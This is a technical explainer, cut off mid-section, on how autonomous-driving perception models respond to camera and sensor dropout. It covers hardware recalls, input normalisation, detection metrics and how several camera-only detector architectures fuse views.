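# Sensor dropout and camera failure in autonomous driving: how different model architectures fail differently

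## How a self-driving car perceives, and three ways it can be wrong when a sensor stops

Sensor dropout happens when a sensor stops delivering some or all of its usable data while the vehicle is driving. A camera image may turn black, a lidar may lose half its field of view, or a loose cable may cut a feed for a second at a time. Much of the software that interprets these feeds consists of neural networks, which compute an output from whatever numbers they receive, even an array of zeros. The car may therefore keep driving after a camera fails, and how it behaves depends largely on how engineers built and trained the model. Some models report an empty road, some detect vehicles that do not exist, and some plan a smooth path that does not account for the lost data.

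### The parts of a driving stack

The driving stack is the chain of sensors and programs that runs from measurement to steering. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a public dataset that is a common reference for the stack's sensors. Two electric cars, each with six cameras, one lidar and five radars, recorded 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore. Annotators drew 3D boxes around the objects at two moments in every second.

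Cameras capture colour and edges, which makes it easy to tell a bicycle from a traffic cone, but a flat image gives only indirect evidence of distance. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. The lidar on the nuScenes cars is accurate to about 2 centimetres, but its range ends at 70 metres and its points are sparse. Radar reaches up to 250 metres and measures speed directly, but it returns even fewer points and locates objects less precisely. The cameras provide little backup for one another. The front and side cameras on the nuScenes cars each cover 70 degrees and point 55 degrees apart, so adjacent views overlap by only 15 degrees. If the front camera fails, no camera covers the central 40 degrees ahead of the car.

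The car also measures its own speed, acceleration and turning rate. These measurements and the navigation command ("turn left") make up the ego status. None of this comes from the cameras, so it is still available when every image is black.

In a conventional stack, separate programs then work in sequence. A detector turns sensor data into a list of 3D boxes, each with a class, size, heading, speed and confidence score. A tracker links boxes over time, so that a van detected at 40 metres and then at 39 metres is treated as one van with a known motion. A planner uses the tracked objects, the map and the ego status to choose a path, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits this division with letting engineers trace failures to a module. Its weakness is at the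 interfaces, where each module discards information that the next one might have needed.

### Four architectures

A camera-only detector has to recover three dimensions from flat images. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) divides these models into two branches. One branch estimates a depth for every pixel and uses it to place image features on a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid around the car. The other searches the image features using queries, learned vectors that each correspond to one possible object, and does not estimate depth explicitly. Many models in both branches also reuse features from earlier frames, which helps them estimate speed.

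A fusion detector combines features from several kinds of sensor in one model, most often cameras and lidar. The model usually projects both sets of features onto the same BEV grid, stacks them and passes the stack through further layers that produce the boxes. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) point out in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* that training can teach the model to rely on the sensor with the better geometry, usually lidar, and leave it with no usable fallback when that sensor fails, even if the other still works.

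An end-to-end planner learns to turn sensor data directly into a path for the car, usually by imitating recorded human driving. Guan and colleagues stress that many such planners keep internal structure rather than being a single opaque block. UniAD, an influential example from 2023, has stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all trained to improve the final path. Most of these planners output a trajectory, which is a series of future positions. Many also take ego status, such as the car's current speed and direction, as an input. This creates a shortcut, because a model can often predict the next few seconds of driving from ego status alone.

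A vision-language driving model starts from a network pretrained on large amounts of images and text. Some of these models answer questions about the scene. Others, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), output a path for the car, often with written reasoning. Guan and colleagues list the risks as hallucination, slow response, difficulty relating what the models see to distances in metres, and written explanations that may describe a different manoeuvre from the one in the path.

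### One street, three failures

Suppose a car is driving along a city street at 50 km/h when its front camera goes black. A delivery van has stopped 40 metres ahead in the same lane, and another car is following close behind.

The model may produce **no detections** in the missing view. The list of objects contains nothing in the lane, and the planner holds its speed. The danger grows with every moment the van stays off the list. For a stationary obstacle, the braking model of Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, reduces to

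$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,(R - v\,t)}$$

where *v* is the car's speed, *R* the distance to the obstacle and *t* the reaction time of the system, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 40 metres the car needs to brake at about 2.7 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. If the van appears on the list one second late, the figure is 4.4 m/s². Two seconds late it is 12 m/s², beyond the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the physical limit, and the car hits the van.

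Short gaps also matter in simulation. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a lead vehicle on a highway disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the lead vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

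The model may instead report a **hallucinated object**, something that is not in the scene. Here it places a pedestrian 15 metres ahead on empty asphalt. The planner brakes hard, and the car behind may not stop in time. If the planner swerves, it may steer into a lane that a cyclist occupies. A hallucinated object can also slow the car gradually. Kaul and colleagues found one in nuScenes that, with all sensors working, persisted for 19 seconds at 20 to 25 metres ahead. The braking it called for was mild at each instant but added up to an unnecessary speed loss of 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) shows both kinds of error on real recordings. In one example, a system kept its speed toward a car parked partly in the lane, with a person at the open trunk. In another, a system braked hard for an oversized box around distant vehicles.

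In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) compared such errors in 18,356 simulated crossings of an intersection without signals. They call every false perception a "hallucination", but here the word covers only objects that do not exist. Missed vehicles multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and phantom vehicles by 2.2. A blind strip 40 degrees wide multiplied them by 3.4. The strip was as wide as the gap a lost front camera leaves on the nuScenes cars, but it lay toward the crossing traffic on the left. The ranking comes from a single intersection and a simple controller that only looks for gaps in traffic. The figures probably understate the effect of a lasting dropout, because the team triggered each fault with a probability between 1% and 50%, so many of the crossings counted as faulty contained little or no fault.

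A **confident error** is a wrong output, often a plausible path or answer, that gives no sign that the evidence for it is missing. On the same street, an end-to-end planner plans a smooth path straight ahead at 50 km/h, through the place where the van is standing. A vision-language model also describes the lane as clear. The immediate physical danger is the same as with no detections, but the error is harder to catch. A nuScenes frame contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians on average, so a simple check could flag a list that suddenly falls to zero on a busy street. A straight path at the current speed, however, looks like thousands of correct paths. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) describes failures of this class, in which every program keeps running while the assumptions passed between them are wrong, and notes that they can get past simple threshold alarms.

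Human supervisors compensate poorly for these failures. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reviews experiments in which driving automation failed without warning. When lane-keeping failed, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often. Drivers also braked later during failures without warning than when they drove manually.

The three kinds of error overlap. For example, an empty object list becomes a confident error as soon as a planner uses it to plan a path and discards the list.

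### What the standard scores hide

Researchers usually grade detectors with two numbers, mean average precision (mAP) and the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Both depend on matching predicted boxes to real objects. Under the nuScenes rules, a predicted box counts as correct if its centre is close enough, on the ground plane, to the centre of a real object of the same class. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that some box matches. Accepting lower-confidence boxes usually raises recall and lowers precision, and plotting precision against recall gives a curve. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve. Caesar and colleagues calculate it after removing the region where either precision or recall is below 10% and rescaling the rest to run from 0 to 1. If nothing remains, AP is zero. mAP averages AP over ten object classes and four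 matching distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres).

NDS adds the quality of the correct boxes:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[\,5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1,\text{mTP}_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The five mTP terms are the mean errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes (such as whether a person is sitting or standing). If a class never reaches 10% recall, the rules set all its errors to 1, so it adds nothing to the sum.

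In a test of one frame with ten real cars and no other class, suppose one model outputs no boxes and another outputs forty, none within 4 metres of a real car. Recall is zero for both, so mAP is zero, every error term is 1, and NDS is zero. The same ambiguity appears at higher scores. A model that detects five of the ten cars with no false positives gets an AP of 0.44. So does a model that detects all ten but adds ten false positives, if its precision stays at one half along the whole precision-recall curve. If their boxes are otherwise perfect, these two models also get the same NDS.

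| Output for ten real cars | Missed cars | False positives | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forty wrong boxes | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Five correct boxes | 5 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Ten correct boxes and ten phantoms | 0 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Zhang and colleagues report 0.0 mAP for fusion detectors that have lost their lidar. We can tell from this score that detection collapsed, but not whether the detectors reported no objects or reported many that weren't there.

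*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) showed that NDS fell both when detections were deleted at random and when random boxes were added. A drop in the score does not identify which error caused it or reflect how urgent that error is. Kaul and colleagues point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists NDS as a metric that directly supports safety, but these gaps make that description too generous.

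Three measures would distinguish the failures: missed objects, false positives per frame, and the confidence of those false positives. Missed objects alone would not, since both zero-scoring models in the example miss all ten cars. Confidence needs its own measure because AP depends on the order of the boxes, not their confidence values. Forty false positives at 0.9 confidence give the same AP as forty at 0.05, but a planner that ignores boxes below 0.3 would brake only for those at 0.9.

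Such counts take little work to produce. The metrics for the nuScenes tracking task already include false alarms per frame and the longest time a tracker loses an object. Kaul and colleagues counted errors on nuScenes cars with all sensors working, following each error over time as one track. CenterPoint, a lidar detector, missed 3,554 tracks and produced 40,172 false ones. BEVFusion, a fusion detector, missed 3,865 and produced 3,440 false ones. These counts depend on the matching rule. Under the 2-metre limit used in that study, a box 2.1 metres off target counts as both a missed car and a phantom.

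### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Planners need a different kind of test, because their output changes what happens next. In open-loop testing, the model receives recorded sensor data and researchers compare its planned path with the recording. The usual measures on nuScenes are L2 error and collision rate. *WorldRFT* (2025) defines L2 error as the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took, and collision rate as how often the planned path would hit another road user. The model's plans don't affect the recording, so if a planner loses its cameras and drifts toward the kerb, its next input still comes from a car that stayed in the middle of the lane.

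In closed-loop testing the model drives, normally in a simulator such as CARLA, and each action changes the next observation, so small errors can accumulate into a crash. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier findings that ego status alone largely explains open-loop distance scores, and that planners with strong open-loop results still collide in interactive scenarios. Closed-loop testing is less realistic, however, because simulated images differ from real ones and simulated drivers may react oddly. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses an intermediate design that lets the tested car move freely and generates its camera views, while the other vehicles replay real trajectories and do not react to it.

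The choice of test matters a great deal when comparing architectures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, found that open-loop loss tracks closed-loop failure rates within a single family of models as data and computing power grow. The relationship does not hold across different architectures.

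## How sensor feeds fail and what the neural network then receives

The front camera in the delivery-van example went black, but a feed can fail in other ways. An image passes through a lens, an image sensor, a serial cable, the driving computer and the driver software that collects the frames. A preprocessing step then converts each frame into a tensor, the array of numbers that the neural network takes as input. A fault at any of these stages can spoil, delay or stop the image. Many driving models have no separate input for each camera's health, so the fault reaches them only as a change in the numbers.

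| Form of failure | What arrives |
|---|---|
| Partly covered | A live image in which dirt, ice or water hides some of the scene |
| Black | Frames on time, with every pixel at or near zero |
| Torn | Frames in which some rows or blocks are missing or belong to another moment |
| Frozen | The same frame again and again |
| Late | Correct frames of a moment that has passed |
| Absent | No frame at all |

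### From the lens to the driver software

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) examined each part of a car's front camera to identify how it could fail and how the failure would affect the image. They list 26 failure modes. Seven can leave the car with no image at all, and the rest alter the image.

Most lens faults, such as dirt, raindrops, ice or scratches, leave the picture live but obstructed. A broken iris or shutter can turn the whole image black or white. Water, heat or an electrical overload can stop the electronics behind the lens. General Motors (GM) found that moisture could get past a weak adhesive bond in the rear-view camera housing of the 2023–2025 Chevrolet Malibu and leave a distorted or blank picture, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V212* (2026), which GM filed with the US National Highway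 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Jaguar recalls over 93K Range Rovers due to water pooling* (Miller, 2026) describes another recall over water around a rear camera.

Faults in the image sensor can cause single dead pixels and dark stripes in the picture. The image signal processor (ISP) turns the sensor's mosaic of red, green and blue readings into a full-colour image, removes noise and corrects lens distortion. If the ISP stops responding, the camera transmits nothing. Ceccarelli and Secci note that the image may freeze if the ISP stalls while correcting distortion.

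The frames then travel to the computer over a fast serial link. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V657* (2025), Toyota described a fault in how 393,838 Tundra and Sequoia vehicles handled this link. The camera data arrived on four parallel lanes, and counters kept the lanes synchronised. When the camera view changed, the sync signal paused, and electrical noise during the pause could make the counters advance separately. The display then showed a half-green, fully green or black picture. Toyota had received reports since 2022, but the returned parts showed no fault. The supplier found the cause only in 2025, by adding noise during the pause.

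The green probably comes from how video formats store colour. Many cameras send one brightness value and two colour values per pixel, where a colour value of 128 means "no colour". If missing data leaves all three values at 0, the standard conversion gives red 0, green 135 and blue 0.

A single fault in the driving computer can remove several camera views at once. Tesla reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025) that a reverse current at power-up could short-circuit the car computer's board and blank the rearview image. Tesla's bulletin for repair technicians, *Update Vehicle Software or Replace Car Computer* (2025), lists the alerts that indicate this fault. The alert names refer to fuses for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and to a 12-volt camera supply, so the short circuit may have affected more than the display.

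A Ford recall is a clearer case of a shared failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165*, Ford investigated resets of an image-processing module after owners lost the rear view and several driver-assistance functions, including lane-keeping assist and blind-spot monitoring. TFLcar's *Nearly 255,000 Ford and Lincoln SUVs Recalled* (2026) lists the four recalled models and their numbers. A test that removes one camera at a time does not cover this kind of fault.

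Software faults can also freeze, delay or block the picture from a working camera. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-315* (2025), Ford traced frozen, missing and delayed rear views to badly ordered operations in wireless communication software unrelated to the camera. Toyota found a timing fault, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V744*, that could briefly freeze the picture if the driver selected reverse within a certain time of switching on the ignition. Toyota estimated that about 1,025,000 US vehicles were involved. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* concerns a software version that left the rear view blank for up to 11 seconds after the driver selected reverse.

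A picture can freeze even if no engineer designed it to. The camera's driver software usually writes each new frame into a memory buffer, and the next program reads whatever the buffer holds. If the camera stops and that program does not check the frame's timestamp, it reads the last frame again. Ford warned that a frozen rear view misrepresents where the vehicle is, and its report lists nothing that would alert the driver. The motoring site CarPro mentions a Toyota minivan owner who saw old images instead of a live view.

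Timestamps can fail too. GM TechLink's *Front View Camera Diagnosis and Part Restriction* lists fault codes for the front camera module on some 2024–2026 GM models, including lost communication and an invalid time-synchronisation signal. Without a reliable clock, the computer cannot determine how old a frame is or match it to data from the other sensors. At 50 km/h the car covers almost 7 metres in half a second, so a frame that is half a second late shows a stopped van that much farther away than it is.

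### What the software passes when no frame arrives

A model built for six cameras typically expects six images of a fixed size, and many programs stop with an error if one is missing. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance whether to substitute a black image, zeros or the last frame, or to remove the view from the computation.

A black image and a tensor of zeros sound like the same thing, but preprocessing makes them different. It usually normalises each colour channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation:

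$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The most common normalization constants come from ImageNet, a large photo collection that researchers use to pretrain image networks. For red, the mean is 123.675 and the standard deviation is 58.395, on a scale from 0 to 255. A black pixel's red value therefore becomes (0 − 123.675) / 58.395, or about −2.12. A zero in the normalized tensor corresponds to a red value of 123.675, close to the middle of the scale. If all three channels are zero throughout the tensor, the network receives a uniform, slightly brownish grey image.

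| What the software passes | Colour it represents (red, green, blue) | Red input | Green input | Blue input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0, 0, 0 | −2.12 | −2.04 | −1.80 |
| Tensor of zeros | 124, 116, 104 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green image from a broken link | 0, 135, 0 | −2.12 | 0.33 | −1.80 |
| White image | 255, 255, 255 | 2.25 | 2.43 | 2.64 |

Some detectors subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the red input for a black pixel is −123.675. The pixels in a real black frame are rarely all exactly zero, because the image sensor produces some noise even with the lens covered, and the image signal processor may brighten it.

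These differences affect how far a test result carries over to a car. Researchers who simulate a lost camera by zeroing the normalised tensor have tested a grey view, and a car whose camera delivers black frames may behave differently. Similarly, if engineers prepare a model for missing cameras by replacing random views with zeros during training, that training does not include the green image that a broken link might deliver.

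Repeating the last frame gives the network a sharp, realistic picture and is reasonable for a very short gap. At 12 frames per second, the rate of the nuScenes cameras, one repeated frame is 83 milliseconds out of date, and a car at 50 km/h has moved 1.2 metres. After a full second it has moved 14 metres. A stationary van that was 40 metres ahead in the repeated frame is then 26 metres away, but a detector may go on reporting it at the old distance.

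Removing the failed camera's view avoids inventing a picture, but the model must be able to run without that view. A network that stacks the features of six cameras in a fixed order needs an input in every position. Transformers are more flexible because they combine features through attention, which is a weighted average. The software can exclude the failed camera's features before the network calculates the weights, so the weights on the remaining features still add up to 1.

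Setting those features to zero does not have the same effect. Attention weights are proportional to *e* raised to a matching score. Suppose a query has a score of 2 with one useful feature and a score of 0 with nine blank ones. The useful feature then gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 9e^0} \approx \frac{7.39}{16.39} \approx 0.45$$

and the blank features take the other 55%. If the software excludes them, the useful feature gets the full weight. Even then, the model may perform poorly if every training example contained all six views.

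When a lidar stops sending data, the list of points is empty. The software may pass this empty list to the model, reuse the previous sweep or skip the model's lidar branch.

### Why a blank image still produces features

The part of the network that processes the camera keeps computing when it receives a tensor of zeros. A convolutional layer multiplies nearby input values by learned weights, adds the results and then often adds a learned constant called a bias. If every input is zero, the weighted sum is zero and the layer outputs only its bias, if it has one. For a black image, the inputs are about −2, so the weighted sum usually contributes to the output as well.

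Many image networks leave out the bias and use batch normalisation after the convolution. This step rescales each feature *y* with statistics collected during training:

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{y-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_y^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

Here μ<sub>y</sub> and σ<sub>y</sub>² are the feature's mean and variance over the training images, γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a feature has a training mean of −0.5, a variance of 1, γ = 1 and β = 0.2, a blank input gives *y* = 0 and *z* = 0.7. The next step in many networks sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so the following layer receives 0.7 across the whole image.

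The features do not stay uniform either. Convolutional layers usually add a border of zeros around their input, so from the second layer onwards the values near the edges differ from those in the middle. Vision transformers add a position code to each patch of the image, so patches with identical pixels still differ. They also use layer normalisation, which rescales each patch's features to a standard spread, so features at a hundredth of their usual strength can come out at nearly full strength.

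A BEV model can still project these leftover features of a blank view into the sector that the camera used to cover. It uses the camera's calibration, which records the camera's position and direction and remains valid after the image disappears. Whether later layers treat the features as empty road, as objects or as nothing at all depends on their training.

### Early experiments with failed images

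Ceccarelli and Secci also ran their failed images through driving software. The models are old and none combines six views, but the experiments show that visible damage to an image is a poor predictor of its effect on a network. The team created 130 versions of failed images from KITTI, a dataset of street scenes recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany. They tested six car detectors, four that use a single camera and two that use a stereo pair. A detection counted only if the predicted box overlapped the real one by at least 70%.

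On clean images, the detectors had an average precision (AP) of 86% to 90% for 2D bounding boxes. Large changes in brightness, with a fully black image at one extreme, drastically reduced AP for all six. This included the stereo detectors, even with only one of their two images altered. Stereo detectors work out distance by comparing the two images, so these models needed the second camera and could not use it as a backup.

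Some damage that looks minor to a person was severe for the detectors. Removing the colour leaves cars easy to recognise, but it cut AP below 10% for most of the detectors, whereas scattering 500 black pixels over the image lowered AP by at most about 4 points. The scores do not show which kind of error caused the drop.

The driving experiment used a trained agent in the CARLA simulator that received one front camera image and the car's speed and planned five points along a path. The agent drove 150 trips with clean images and 150 for each of 17 image failures, about 80 hours of simulated driving. With clean images, the car had 4 collisions. Black images were among the five worst failures, yet some trips on straight roads still succeeded. On those trips, the car drove forward blindly and reached its destination because nothing was in the way, so a score based on completed trips counts the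 error as a success.

Ceccarelli and Secci left out failures that produce no image, such as a dead image signal processor or an electrical overload. Their results therefore cover a camera that delivers black frames, but not one that stops sending frames, in which case the software has to substitute other input.

### How often feeds fail in practice

The best public records concern rear-view cameras. Carmakers have recalled about 21 million vehicles in the United States over these cameras since 2018, according to a Bloomberg analysis of NHTSA data reported in Carscoops' *Backup Cameras Have Triggered 21 Million Recalls*. Recalls rose from about 307,000 vehicles in 2018 to 5.84 million in 2025, and the first half of 2026 added 2.93 million. An earlier count by Carscoops (2025) found 181 recalls covering 12.3 million vehicles and attributed most of the recalls to software. The two counts evidently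 use different rules, since the earlier one is higher than Bloomberg's for 2021 (1.2 million vehicles against about 504,000) and lower for 2023 (1.7 million against 2.88 million).

US law explains part of the total. According to Motor1's *The Screenification Of Cars Is Creating A New Problem* (2026), new passenger vehicles have had to show the driver a clear rear image since May 2018. A black screen or a delayed picture can therefore trigger a recall even if the camera works. Most of these cameras feed a display for the driver, and a broken display does not affect a neural network that receives the same feed by another route. Leaking housings, unstable links and failed computers are more relevant, because driving cameras depend on similar parts.

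A recall also counts every vehicle that might have the defect, including those whose picture never failed. The number of reported problems varies widely between recalls. The largest share here comes from a GM recall over weak adhesive in camera assemblies, covered in Daily Voice's *Rearview Camera Issues Prompt Recall Of 300K+ Buick, Chevy Vehicles* (2026). The other figures come from the carmakers' defect reports to NHTSA.

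| Recall | Vehicles recalled | Reported problems | Reports per 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM small SUVs, weak camera adhesive | 306,511 | 33,365 complaints | 10.9 |
| GM Malibu, moisture in the camera | 276,879 | 19,117 complaints | 6.9 |
| Tesla, short circuit in the computer | 239,382 | 887 warranty claims | 0.37 |
| Ford, software resets | 1,075,299 | 232 warranty claims | 0.02 |

These figures are not failure rates. GM described the complaints it received as only potentially related to the defect, and one owner may complain twice. Warranty claims probably miss many short failures, since a driver whose screen recovers after a reboot has little reason to visit a dealer. The figures also come only from models with a known defect, so they don't represent cameras in general.

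Neither carmakers nor NHTSA appears to publish field failure rates for the cameras that feed driving models. Ceccarelli and Secci had to leave risk ratings out of their 2020 catalogue because they lacked such reference data. Useful rates would be given per million kilometres, separately for black, frozen, late and absent feeds, since each gives the network a different input.

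## Camera-only detectors and the loss of one or all views

A camera-only detector has no lidar or radar, and in most directions only one camera covers the scene. If the front camera fails, the current images won't show a van 40 metres ahead. The detector's output then depends on how image features enter its 3D calculation. Many of the camera-only detectors that researchers have tested build on four designs published between 2020 and 2022, and each design responds differently to a lost view.

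The effect also depends on how the system handles the lost view. A black image still produces residual features, but the software can instead set those features to zero or mask the view, which excludes it from the calculation.

### Lift-splat: spreading pixels over the grid

Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, introduced the design behind most depth-based detectors. For each pixel, the network predicts a context vector **c**, which describes what the pixel shows, and a probability α<sub>d</sub> for each possible depth *d*, in one-metre steps from 4 to 45 metres. The "lift" step gives every depth along the pixel's line of sight its share of the context vector:

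$$\mathbf{c}_d = \alpha_d\,\mathbf{c}$$

The "splat" step uses the camera's calibration to place these points on a BEV grid of 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide, and adds up everything that falls into the same cell. A convolutional network then reads the grid and marks vehicles, lanes or road.

If the network assigns a high probability to the van being 40 metres away, nearly all of the context vector goes into the van's cells. A black image contains no depth information, but the probabilities still add up to 1, so the network spreads the whole residual vector along each line of sight. If the probabilities are roughly equal, each depth gets about one fortieth of the vector, which leaves weak features across the sector. A view with zeroed features adds nothing to the grid, and masking the view has the same effect because this step is a sum.

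The sum also lets the number of cameras vary. Philion and Fidler trained a model on four of the six nuScenes cameras and then tested it with all six. Without retraining, its intersection over union (IoU) for cars rose from 26.5 to 27.9. IoU is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the total area that either covers. They also trained a model with one random camera removed from every sample. It coped better with missing cameras and was the most accurate with all six working.

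Removing one camera from a trained model made its output fuzzier in the region that camera had covered, but did not always leave that region empty. Without the front camera, the network extended the lane and the drivable area ahead of the car, where it had no current image of the road.

### BEVFormer: sampling the images from each grid cell

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFormer*, reversed the direction. Their model starts with one query for each grid cell. It places several reference points at different heights above the cell, projects them into the camera images and samples the features around them. For the query *Q<sub>p</sub>* at cell *p*, the result is

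$$\text{SCA}(Q_p,F)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}_{\text{hit}}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{V}_{\text{hit}}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{ref}}}\text{DeformAttn}\bigl(Q_p,\,\mathcal{P}(p,i,j),\,F^i\bigr)$$

Here V<sub>hit</sub> is the set of cameras whose images contain the projected points, *F<sup>i</sup>* is the feature map of camera *i*, and P(*p*, *i*, *j*) is the pixel position of reference point *j* in that camera. DeformAttn takes a weighted average of a few features near that position.

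The attention weights add up to 1 within each camera, and the model then averages the results over the cameras in V<sub>hit</sub>. V<sub>hit</sub> depends only on geometry, so a failed camera still counts toward the average and none of its weight moves to a working one.

In the middle of the front sector, V<sub>hit</sub> contains only the front camera. If that camera's features are zero, the query gets no content from the images and keeps its learned values and whatever the model carried over from earlier frames. If the software masks the camera, V<sub>hit</sub> is empty and the code must avoid dividing by zero.

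### DETR3D: projecting one point per object

The queries in DETR3D stand for possible objects instead of grid cells. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DETR3D*, found that accuracy stopped improving at about 900 queries. In each of six layers, a small network turns every query **q** into a 3D reference point, which is a guess at the centre of an object. The model projects the point into each camera *m*, samples a feature **f**<sub>km</sub> at four image scales *k*, and updates the query:

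$$\mathbf{f}=\frac{1}{\sum_k\sum_m\sigma_{km}+\varepsilon}\sum_k\sum_m\sigma_{km}\,\mathbf{f}_{km},\qquad \mathbf{q}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{q}+\mathbf{f}$$

The value σ<sub>km</sub> is 1 if the point falls inside the image and 0 otherwise, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. As in BEVFormer, σ<sub>km</sub> depends only on geometry, not on whether the camera works.

If every sampled feature is zero, then **f** is zero and the images leave the query unchanged. The query still contains a prior, a typical object position learned from the training data and shared by all scenes. The detector therefore still produces a box, and the classifier assigns it a confidence score. Most queries match no object during training, which favours low confidence, but the formula does not guarantee it.

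### PETR: comparing each query with every image token

*PETR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides the camera features into tokens that each cover 16 by 16 pixels. At a resolution of 1408 by 512, this gives 2,816 tokens per camera and 16,896 for six cameras. The model adds a position embedding to each token to encode the 3D points along its line of sight. It then compares every query with all the tokens instead of projecting points into the images.

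The pseudo-code in *FQ-PETR* (2025) shows that the position embedding **p**<sub>j</sub> enters the comparison but not the content that the query retrieves. Without the learned projections and scaling, the calculation is

$$s_j=\mathbf{q}\cdot(\mathbf{f}_j+\mathbf{p}_j),\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

When a camera goes black, its image features **f**<sub>j</sub> lose their content, but its position embeddings stay the same because they come from the calibration. A query for an object straight ahead can still match the front camera's tokens strongly and give them most of its attention weight unless they are masked.

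### A worked example in the overlap between two cameras

Suppose a car is where the front and front-left views overlap, and each camera supplies a feature of strength 1. BEVFormer and DETR3D average the two and get 1. Zeroing the front view lowers the average to (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. DETR3D takes eight samples, from two cameras at four scales, and four of them are now zero, so its average is also 0.5. If the software masks the front view instead, the model averages only the working camera's features and gets 1 again.

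Suppose two camera tokens in PETR each have a matching score of 3, with 2 from position and 1 from image content. If one token's image features are zeroed, it keeps its position score of 2. The working token gets an attention weight of *e*³ / (*e*³ + *e*²) ≈ 0.73, and the zeroed token gets the remaining 0.27. A black view can also receive attention weight this way, and its residual features add noise to the output.

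| How the design combines views | Both working | Front view zeroed | Front view masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (lift-splat) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average (BEVFormer, DETR3D) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attention (PETR) | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |

DETR3D and similar models add the camera signal to a query that already contains a prior. When half of that signal is lost, the prior has more influence on the box, and the confidence may fall below the planner's threshold.

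Masking helps only if another camera shows the object. Wang and colleagues counted 18,147 boxes in the nuScenes validation set whose centres were visible to more than one camera, 9.7% of the total. Only the front camera shows the van straight ahead, so when PETR's front view is masked, the query's weight moves to tokens from cameras that do not show it. The weights still add up to 1, so they do not indicate that the relevant evidence is missing.

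### Measured losses with one missing view

*PETRv2* (2022), which extends PETR with an earlier frame, treated a "camera miss" as one of three common sensor errors, along with calibration noise and delay. *M-BEV* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested the same detector by removing one camera and its earlier frames at a time.

| Missing view | mAP | NDS | Mean position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 48.5 | 0.75 m |
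| Front | 30.2 | 42.4 | 0.78 m |
| Front right | 32.9 | 43.6 | 0.84 m |
| Front left | 33.6 | 44.1 | 0.82 m |
| Back | 21.8 | 36.2 | 1.02 m |
| Back left | 35.1 | 45.7 | 0.79 m |

The rear camera matters most for the score, probably because it has a wider field of view than the others. That doesn't make it the most important camera for safety, since the score gives no extra weight to objects in the car's path.

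NDS understates the loss because half of the score measures only the boxes that match real objects. Without the rear camera, mAP falls by 45% but NDS by only 25%.

The mean position error rose by 35%, while the errors in size, heading, speed and attributes changed much less. If the detector had only stopped reporting objects behind the car, the boxes elsewhere should have stayed about as accurate as before. Losing the rear view apparently also made some of the remaining boxes less accurate.

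Chen and colleagues added a module that reconstructs a missing view. During training, it hides the features of random cameras and learns to predict them from the remaining views. With the rear camera missing, the module raised mAP from 21.8 to 32.1 and reduced the position error to 0.73 metres. With the front camera missing, it raised mAP only from 30.2 to 32.6. The neighbouring cameras show little of what is directly behind the car, so much of the gain with the rear camera missing may come from correcting errors that the missing view caused in boxes elsewhere.

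### RoboBEV: many detectors under the same tests

The largest comparison is RoboBEV, by Xie and colleagues, which covers 33 models, 30 of them camera-only. It applies eight kinds of damage to the nuScenes validation images, each at three levels. Six concern lighting, weather and image quality. The other two simulate lost data:

- Camera Crash removes two, four or five of the six cameras.
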